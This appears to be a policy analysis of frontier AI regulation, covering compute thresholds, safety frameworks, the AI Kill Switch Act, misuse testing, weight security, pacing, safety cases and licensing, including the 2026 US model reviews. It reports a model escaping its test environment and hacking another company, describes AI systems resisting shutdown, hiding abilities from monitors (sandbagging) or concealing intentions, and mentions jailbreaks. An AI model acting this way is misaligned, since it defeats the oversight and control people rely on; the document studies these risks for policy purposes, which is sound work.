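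Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. A training threshold misses this gain because the extra computing happens after training and varies from one user to the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan traced the problem to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, rather than making it much larger than GPT-4 as many people had expected, and the model did better the longer it ran. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

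Even the training total is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether it should include the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. If the foreign laboratory used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate such data, its total would be 8 × 10^25 without that computing and 1.1 × 10^26 with it, and American rules would apply only at the higher figure. A model that goes on learning after release raises a similar question because its total keeps growing. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, it is also unclear whether a new model with that design should be covered. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them under the threshold.

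A low threshold, by contrast, covers too much. In an October 2026 post, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that Anthropic's draft bill would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). "Most" is probably an exaggeration, but a well-funded start-up can afford a training run of that size, which costs about $16 million at the prices used earlier.

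A minimum cost would answer much of this objection. A late amendment to SB 1047 added the condition that training must also have cost more than $100 million in computing. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million now, but if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, it will cost less than $100 million in about eighteen months. The bill would then have stopped covering such a run without being amended. That would suit a regulator worried about burdening small firms, but it would be a mistake for one worried about dangerous capabilities, because a run of the same size produces a stronger model each year.

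### How a regulator would notice

A regulator can look for both kinds of error by testing models on each side of the line. It would run the same tests, of hacking ability or help with pathogens, on the covered models and on a sample of the others, especially open-weight models and those just below the line. If some uncovered models do as well as covered ones, the line is too high or based on the wrong measure. If many covered models have no dangerous abilities beyond those of models that anyone can download for free, the line is too low. The testers would have to give each model plenty of time and computing power to answer, or they would underrate models like o1.

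Other signs would come from ordinary supervision. Several developers might report totals just under the threshold, which would suggest that they were designing their training runs to stay below it. Serious incidents might involve developers that had never had to register. Auditors might spend most of their time on old models that no longer worried anyone.

Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator could correct only one of these errors. The bill requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of more efficient methods and hardware. But the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds. More efficient methods make smaller training runs dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, and the Under Secretary would have to go back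 to Congress to do that. The EU's Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold.

The bill's timetable for updating its thresholds is also slow. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. At recent rates, the computing used in the largest training runs grows about 25-fold in two years, while the computing needed to match a given model's performance falls at least ninefold.

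### How many models will cross the lines

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP was expected to grow quickly from the start. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first such model and forecast the total under three scenarios.

| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
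|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI got these numbers by projecting the size of each year's largest training run, then assuming that other models would be distributed below it much as they have been since 2010. The forecast covers only notable models, such as those that advance the state of the art or attract many citations. It excludes secret models and counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. If a regulator counted each fine-tuned version separately, its list would be much longer.

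The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower, so it will cover that many models sooner. In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, which puts the EU about a year and a half ahead. By this rough estimate, more than 200 models would exceed the EU's threshold some time in 2028.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The number of companies will probably grow much more slowly than the number of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, and proposed that the law cover those firms directly. The rules would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a set amount. Its duties would cover everything it does that creates risk. They compared this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change faster than legislators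 can describe them.

The proposal avoids several problems with compute thresholds. Its rules would have covered OpenAI when the company released o1-mini, however little compute the model took, and nobody would have had to decide how to count a failed training run. The regulator could also look into matters that aren't specific to one model, such as whether a company protects its research secrets or could detect an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

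The FRONTIER bill bases its coverage partly on the developer and partly on the model. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte presented its requirements as tiered by developer size, and the bill counts a company's AI spending regardless of how the company accounts for it. But the bill covers a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and the required safety framework has to cover only the company's frontier models. A large laboratory could therefore leave a small, capable model below that threshold out of its framework. Extending the framework to all of a covered company's general-purpose models would close this gap at little cost, since the company already has the staff and procedures.

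Rules that apply to companies based on their spending are less help with developers who spend little. The foreign laboratory might keep its budget low by learning from other firms' models, and the small group spends almost nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not want these to be the only rules, and noted that many harmful uses of AI, including identity fraud, are already crimes. A spending threshold works well for the few firms whose budgets are too large to hide. For everyone else, lawmakers have to regulate particular acts, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model or removing its safeguards, regardless of the person's budget.

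## Turning a safeguard into a legal requirement

A law that covers a developer must specify what the developer has to do. Lawmakers can require a particular feature, such as seat belts in every car. They can set a result and leave the method to the manufacturer, for example by limiting the injury readings from a crash-test dummy. Or they can require a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for managing them and follow that plan. Most laws on frontier AI so far rely on plans, largely because nobody yet knows which features or results to require.

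### What the regulator has to know

Compliance is easiest to check when the law requires a specific feature. But the regulator has to know in advance that the feature works, and has to rewrite the rule when engineers find something better.

A rule that requires a result lets engineers choose their methods, but the regulator must decide how much harm to tolerate and have a test to measure it. Often no such test exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the most important duties in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist.

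A duty to plan requires the least knowledge from the regulator at the start, since each firm works out the details for its own systems. The regulator still has to tell a good plan from a poor one, and the plans that firms wrote voluntarily were mostly poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Copying the best existing practice on every criterion would have raised any company's score to 54%.

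All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. They often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most avoided firm commitments with phrases like "may consider". The scores cover what companies wrote rather than what they did, but a court would have to apply that wording. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, so a developer that promises little has little it can be fined for. Stelling and colleagues also found it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

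| Law or bill | Kind of duty | What a covered developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Plan that meets set criteria | Manage systemic risks; signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework is one way to show compliance |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Plan | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Plan, with a loosely worded result | Follow a published framework; for the largest firms, an outside assessor judges whether risk mitigation is "acceptable" |
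| SAFE AI draft | Plan and result, with power to prescribe limits | Write a framework, meet government safety standards and keep within limits on growth |
| MONITOR Act | Result, in effect | Obtain approval before releasing a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Prescribed feature | Keep a working means of shutting a system down |

Many advocacy groups want the government to write the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The SAFE AI draft goes furthest toward this. It would require safety frameworks (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and models would also have to meet standards set by officials. Most of the draft's measures would take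 effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered its biggest problem. At the recent rate of growth, the computing used in the largest training runs would increase about elevenfold in that time.

Such standards could be based on a hazard scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months and list the safeguards that each level requires. The idea comes from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The comparison is useful, but AI is harder to classify. A laboratory generally knows which pathogen it is handling, whereas a developer has to find out by testing what its model can do, and may miss something.

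### Slowing or stopping a system

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the clearest example of a bill that would require a specific feature. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system through a hosted service or similar connection, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing worth more than $100 million to develop it. It would not cover developers that only publish weights, who cannot switch off other people's copies.

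Within 90 days of the bill's passage, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to be able to:

1. stop the system from running, and so from producing answers or taking actions;
2. cut off its users;
3. suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky;
4. shut the whole system down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated response, matched to how severe and immediate the danger is. A company might slow the system, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move a customer's operations to a backup or an earlier version. The last option matters if a hospital or an electricity company depends on the system. The Secretary must weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the bill does not require the Secretary to adopt any of these milder steps.

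Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Investigators need the weights as well as the records because they can't reproduce the incident from the records alone.

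The bill's sponsors cite two incidents from 2026. In the first, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the second, the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their advanced hacking abilities. In August, Lieu cited further unauthorised hacks as a reason to pass the bill by the end of the year (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

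Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both incidents, but its wording doesn't fit either very well. The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, and the bill limits the term to tests in a controlled environment. The government could therefore argue that a break-in at another company is no longer part of a test. OpenAI could reply that the episode began in structured testing, a term the bill does not define.

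The Anthropic case is harder to fit because the Secretary may order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, and great skill at hacking is not an incident. The bill's graduated steps, by contrast, are meant for cases with evidence of a credible risk. Congress could use the same trigger for the Secretary's orders. That would cover the Anthropic case but also let an official shut down a product before any incident had occurred.

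A drill would be good evidence that a company meets the basic duty. The company would stop a system that was serving customers, and an inspector would time the shutdown and check that no copies were still running. The bill sets no time limit, and a shutdown that takes six hours may be useless against a fast cyberattack. Officials would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdown, a deadline three months after the one for the binding rule.

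A drill can't show whether the switch would work against a system that resists it. During a drill, the system has no reason to hide copies of itself or tamper with its monitor, or it may not yet be able to. Researchers can build tests that tempt a model to resist, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it. For now, a regulator can certify that the switch works on a cooperative system and require the controls to run on machines the model cannot reach.

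### Resisting misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

Current laws mostly deal with misuse by requiring plans for catastrophic risk. California's law defines this as the risk of more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The July FRONTIER text uses the same figures, and its list of ways a model might contribute includes giving help that "is not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

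That phrase could let a developer argue that its model adds no risk because an open-weight model already gives the same help. The bill partly addresses this by exempting only information available in a similar form from sources other than foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models). Without that limit, one careless release could lower the standard for every other developer.

Testers can check whether a model has a dangerous ability by comparing novices who use it with novices who use other sources, on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. They can check whether its safeguards hold by sending it dangerous requests, some of them disguised, and counting how often it complies. The second test needs a large sample. If a model refuses all 300 requests, testers can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of requests of the same kind. But at a 1%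 failure rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model refuses all 3,000 requests, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and at 0.1% that person's chance falls to about 10%.

These calculations assume that real attackers make requests like the testers'. They won't always, and a single new trick may defeat a safeguard that has passed thousands of tests, so a developer also needs to detect repeated attempts and suspend the accounts making them. No one can yet measure how much a model raises the chance of an attack, since that depends on who wants to carry one out and what else they need. A model might also hide an ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

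### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can remove its safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open one. According to Brookings, the framework required by California's law must describe the cybersecurity protecting unreleased weights. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large developer to explain how it protects nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The developer would also have to report unauthorised access to those weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Neither California's law nor the House bill sets a minimum level of security.

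Prescribing specific features would work better for this safeguard than for most others. A rule could limit how many employees can access the weights, require two people to approve any transfer, and limit how much data may leave the machines that store the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is two gigabytes a day, copying them out within the limit would take 1,000 days. The limit would be harder to set for machines that answer customers' requests, because they routinely have to send out a lot of data.

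Inspectors can check a company's security controls and hire specialists to try to break in. If the specialists fail, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed, because it may have much more time and money and can bribe or threaten employees. The absence of a known theft is also weak evidence of security, since a skilled thief would try to leave no trace. A sensible rule would specify the kind of attacker a company must be able to withstand and require that testers have comparable resources, though nobody can certify security against every state.

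### Human oversight and the pace of AI research

The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight." This power responds to a concern that AI systems might do so much of the work of building their successors that people no longer understand or control the result. Developers have made little progress on this danger. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks typically described open research problems where they should have listed measures against loss of control.

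A regulator could require a named person to approve each large training run and each change to a safety system, and could inspect the records. It would be much harder to show that the person understood what they approved. An engineer who approves 400 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A rule could set a minimum time per change, but a person can look at code for ten minutes without understanding it. Planting faulty changes among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch would measure attention, but not whether reviewers could spot a mistake that neither they nor the testers had imagined.

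The draft would also let CAISI require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. This is a legal form of what many in the field call pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction.

A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but it requires an agreed scale, and different benchmarks can give quite different rates of progress. Inputs such as computing are easier to measure, but better methods let a firm do more with the same inputs. If a rule allowed a firm's largest training run only to double each year while methods became three times as efficient, effective computing would still grow sixfold. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, it would grow twentyfold.

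SB 27, a California bill introduced in December, would limit how very large developers conduct frontier research. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing that such a developer may use for this research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The developer also could not use a frontier model internally to automate the research for a set period after the model's weights last changed. During that period, it could still train and test the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a similar delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

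An inspector could check both limits in SB 27 against computing records, but each has a weakness. The cap on research's share of computing allows a company to double its research by doubling everything else it runs. The delay starts again whenever the weights change, so a company that retrained a model to fix a safety fault might have to wait longer before using it. An exemption for safety fixes would help, but someone would have to decide which changes qualify.

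### Rewriting a vague duty

Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations would judge the largest developers against a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a phrase that leaves a lot open. The July text defines it as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

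Suppose a developer expects $100 billion in benefits from a model and estimates a 1% chance that it will cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another assessor puts the chance at 20%, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model fails. No test can determine which probability is right. The definition also permits a larger risk of disaster as the expected profits and other benefits rise, although the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

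Stelling and colleagues recommend pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a corresponding level of strength, and if they can't, the developer stops until they do. A clause for biological weapons written in this way might read:

> Before offering a frontier model to the public, a developer must have an approved laboratory compare novices who use the model without its safeguards to novices who use no AI model. If the first group completes at least 50% more of the set tasks, the developer must not offer it to the public until the model has refused all of 3,000 dangerous requests drawn from the laboratory's secret collection. The regulator must replace the collection every six months. This clause expires after two years unless the regulator renews it.

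The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need trials to choose better ones. But a developer could tell in advance what it had to achieve, and a second laboratory could repeat the test. If the developer released a model after 40 failures, the government could prove a breach without having to convince a judge of its estimate of how likely a pandemic was.

The new clause is much narrower. It covers biological weapons but not cyberattacks, loss of control or any danger its drafters failed to foresee. It also does not account for benefits, so it could hold back a model that would help researchers develop vaccines, although the developer could still offer the model to selected laboratories. Developers might train their models to pass the test without making them much safer in other respects, and a firm that meets the required number has less legal reason to do better.

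A test may also stay in law after the evidence no longer supports it. Early in 2024, a regulator might reasonably have measured a model's danger from its quick answers. By the end of that year, such a test would have underrated o1, which did better when it had longer to reason. Once the law requires a test, laboratories invest in it and companies design their products around it, so many people have reason to defend it. An expiry date helps, but a useful rule may then lapse if the regulator is slow or short of staff.

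The FRONTIER bill is meant to avoid this problem by letting each verification organisation propose its own tests. Applicants for a licence have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and can later lose it if the methods become obsolete. This makes it less likely that the whole industry will depend on one bad test, but two developers could face different standards for the same danger. It would be better to have a small set of common tests that officials could update without going back to Congress, and to let assessors add others.

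### Arguing that a system is safe

A law could require a safety case for dangers that no common test covers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For example, a developer might have to justify the claim that a new model, offered through the developer's own service, will not escape the developer's control. It would break the claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and explain why they are enough together. The regulator would look for a step in the argument that doesn't hold.

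Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do the dangerous thing, for instance because it repeatedly fails at the tasks an escape would require. This is the easiest kind to test, but it stops working as models improve. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of harm but claims that filters, monitors and shutdown mechanisms will prevent it. The evidence would include attempts to defeat those measures. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. This kind has the weakest evidence, because a model that was hiding its intentions might behave just as well in tests.

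A safety case can adapt to a system that nobody had in mind when Congress passed the law. It also forces the developer to state its assumptions, so a later incident can prove one of them wrong. If a model gets past a monitor that the safety case relied on, the developer should have to restrict the model until it has fixed the safety case. But the developer writes the case and knows the system far better than the regulator. Officials would need enough expertise to challenge the case, and the law would still have to state how much risk is acceptable, or "safe enough" would be as vague as the phrase in the FRONTIER Act.

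## Requiring government permission before training or release

A regulator can examine a developer's evidence before the developer acts or after something has gone wrong. California takes the second approach, so a company can release a frontier model without permission, but the state can later fine the company for breaking its own safety framework. Under a licensing system, the company would have to convince an official before releasing the model.

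*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) attributes support for licensing to how severe the harm could be. Legal liability makes a company pay for damage it has already done, but payment does little to make up for an epidemic. Requiring permission in advance also suits irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. But safe models have to wait for approval too, and officials may reject some that would have done no harm.

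If officials are understaffed, a law that relies on later penalties may let a dangerous model reach the public before anyone examines it, while a law that requires a licence may leave a harmless model waiting in a queue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal between the two, a September draft by Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. Releases would go ahead unless officials acted. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December, would require approval before each release, and ControlAI, a campaign group, wants licences for training as well.

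| Rule | What happens if officials do nothing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duties enforced afterwards | The developer goes ahead | California's SB 53 |
| Power to block | The developer goes ahead | Senate negotiators' draft; SAFE AI draft |
| Waiting period | The developer goes ahead when the time is up | SB 27, for using new models in AI research |
| Licence | The developer has to wait | MONITOR Act; ControlAI's proposal |

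### Which activities would need a licence

Smith divided frontier model development into three stages that a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and releasing it. Microsoft, for example, might need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would then need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead require a single licence for release and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. That design is simpler, but a thief could copy a poorly guarded model before its developer applied for the licence.

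ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes separate licences:

1. A training licence for any model that will take more than 10^25 FLOP.
2. A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
3. An application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the work brought no significant gain in capability.

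The compute licence would cover small facilities. About 100 chips of the kind used in the earlier cost example reach 10^17 operations a second at peak speed, and renting them for a year would cost about $1.8 million. At 35% utilisation, they would take nine years to perform 10^25 FLOP, but just over three days to perform the 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning by the small group in the earlier comparison. The group could avoid the licensed data centres by using ten chips for about a month, which weakens the case for setting the threshold so low.

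Automatic approval would spare most small businesses a long wait. It could also let through the modification regulators most want to stop, because training away a model's refusals may add no new capability. The application form would therefore need questions about safeguards as well as new capabilities.

MONITOR is narrower. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a full licensing regime for advanced models, but independent verification organisations would do the testing instead of the government. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them. Approval before release would not by itself cover a company's internal use of a model. The SAFE AI draft would have government evaluators test models before internal use too,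 and in September ARI and its allies asked the Senate for examinations before both internal use and release.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose the large laboratory from the earlier comparison wants to train a new model under a system like ControlAI's. Its application would describe the planned training run and the data centre, and include a risk management plan that matched the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The plan would have to explain how the laboratory would shut the AI system down if the risk became unacceptable. Unlike the July FRONTIER bill, the law would also have to cover companies that have not yet started training a frontier model.

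Officials have little evidence before training begins because there is no model to test. They can inspect the laboratory's security, review its past conduct and look at smaller models trained in the same way. Smith proposed requiring tests at regular intervals during training, before release and afterwards. For instance, a licence might let the laboratory use the first tenth of its planned computing and continue only if the tests raised no concerns. Smith also warned that the science of evaluation was at a very early stage, and that leading developers were still discovering new abilities in models they had already released.

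The decision requires officials who can judge this evidence. Smith considered the Commerce Department, for its experience with export controls; the Energy Department, for its national laboratories and experience handling nuclear secrets; and a new agency. Any of them would need technical staff and the ability to act quickly. On the median forecast given earlier, developers would train roughly 70 models a year above 10^25 FLOP in the three years to mid-2028. A team that reviewed one model at a time and spent 18 days on each would finish about 20 a year, so the regulator would need at least four such teams to review them all, and more if fine-tuned versions counted separately.

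Approval would usually come with conditions. Smith suggested secure hardware, limits on who can reach the weights, programmes to detect disloyal employees, and monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs after release. Officials could also allow a release to a few customers first, which would give them some evidence from real use while the developer can still withdraw the model.

The licence should expire after a fixed term, because people keep finding new uses for a model and new ways around its safeguards, even when the model itself has not changed. The regulator should also review the licence after each major change to the model. Otherwise, a change made the day after approval would go unreviewed until the licence expired.

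If a laboratory broke one of ControlAI's prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. The prohibitions would apply even to models below the thresholds, and they include bans on building AI that surpasses human intelligence at general tasks or that improves other AI systems. Deleting a system during an investigation would be a mistake, because investigators need its weights. Withdrawing the licence for an open-weight model would not recall the copies people already have, so officials need much stronger evidence to approve the release of weights than to approve a service they can later switch off.

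### The American reviews of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government began deciding when some frontier models could reach the public, though Congress had passed no licensing law. The lead-up began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also sets up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that companies had argued that a longer timeline would slow their products. One clause of the order prohibits using the framework to create a "mandatory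 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. Later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.

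On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the legal basis for the export controls, the technical evaluations, and the criteria for restoring access or approving licences, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. They wanted answers by June 26. That day, the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

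Also on June 26, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and declined to publish it.

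The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Officials decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. No statute required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen the government force a competitor's products offline. The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

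The administration says it leads by keeping government out of the way. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited American success partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". On this view, OpenAI agreed to a request, and the controls on Anthropic were a separate matter of export law.

That distinction is legally correct but not very persuasive in practice. OpenAI disclosed its plans, accepted a condition and launched broadly after officials approved, which is most of what an applicant for a licence does. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, but two weeks after June 12, a company in its position would not have needed a threat to cooperate. The arrangement lacked the published criteria, deadline and way to appeal that protect applicants under licensing.

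In their letter of August 3, the senators asked about most of these gaps. Their nine questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, the officials responsible, and whether a company could submit evidence or appeal. They also asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and whether it kept records of changes it had informally asked developers to make. They supported reviews in principle but wanted a basis in statute. Schiff was one of the five senators. Hashim and colleagues observed that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's approach.

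The reviews also missed a danger inside the laboratory. OpenAI's models escaped from a test, as described earlier, in the same month that the government cleared GPT-5.6. A permission requirement that covered only the public launch could not have prevented the escape.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written for AI as Normal Technology when GPT-4 was the leading model. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing requirement. To find them, the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs, and as training became cheaper it would have to watch ever smaller ones. They concluded that enforcement would require extraordinary powers and unprecedented international cooperation, and would gain a few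 years at most.

They supported this with two examples. The cost of training an image classifier to a given performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took 60 days on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. That would cost about $800,000 to $2.3 million at the cloud prices they cite, but they estimate the real cost was below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. The image classifier's cost fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Researchers now estimate faster declines for language models, which strengthens the argument.

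Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that licensing would leave advanced AI to a handful of companies. If thousands of products relied on one model, a single flaw could expose them all, and a job applicant rejected by that model might be turned away everywhere. Those few companies would also gain influence over public opinion and the rules. The two preferred to have academics, companies and nonprofit organisations build and evaluate leading models.

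Supporters of licensing can reply that it would be useful even if some developers evaded it. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability is usually a large firm that regulators can easily find, and delaying its release gives others time to repair vulnerable software. The cost of training already concentrates the industry severely without licences, and a high threshold with automatic approval for minor changes would spare most small firms the licensing process. Smith nevertheless warned that complicated or overly broad rules could entrench a few powerful companies.

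The events of 2026 support some of these premises better than others. Officials took two leading models offline worldwide within hours, without needing surveillance of data centres. They used an unusual power without public criteria, but it worked against a large company. Nobody tested it against a developer in hiding, which is the most important case for the claim about extraordinary powers.

An estimate of "a few years" now looks too generous, at least for hacking ability, because open-weight models trail the frontier there by only about half a year, and an American licence does not bind a company that publishes its weights from China. A licence in one country is more likely to delay the spread of that ability by months than by years, though months are still valuable if defenders use them.

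The evidence on concentration is mixed. Limited previews gave selected partners an advantage, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. But the June controls hurt one of the leading firms, and one summer is too short to show whether reviews discourage new firms.

Legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revived the debate over industry influence in November. It would let the government block risky training, require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and include the 60-to-90-day wait described earlier. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something similar.

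The charge has some merit because Anthropic would have a say in what counts as "risky" or "much stronger". But the restrictions would apply mainly to Anthropic and its closest rivals, and a block on training covers a period before release that release approval does not. The waiting period also requires less work from officials than a licence does, because the developer can proceed when it ends. It is useful only if the evaluators can find a problem within 90 days and someone has the power to act on it.

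### Signs that a licensing system is failing

Secret criteria are the easiest failure to recognise. A developer should be able to predict roughly what result its model will get, and should receive written reasons if officials refuse permission. Some secrecy is legitimate, because publishing test questions about weapons would help attackers and companies that wanted to train their models for the test. The regulator can keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark. Senator Warner's office (2026) complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, and withholding the August framework made that complaint hard to answer.

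Favouritism is harder to prove. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration treating one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other, or delaying a company whose competitor the president's family had invested in. These cases were hypothetical, but suspicion was predictable because the government had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. An outside reviewer could compare the waiting times and conditions for models of similar ability. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 12, but the difference is weak evidence of favouritism because Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, while OpenAI postponed a launch.

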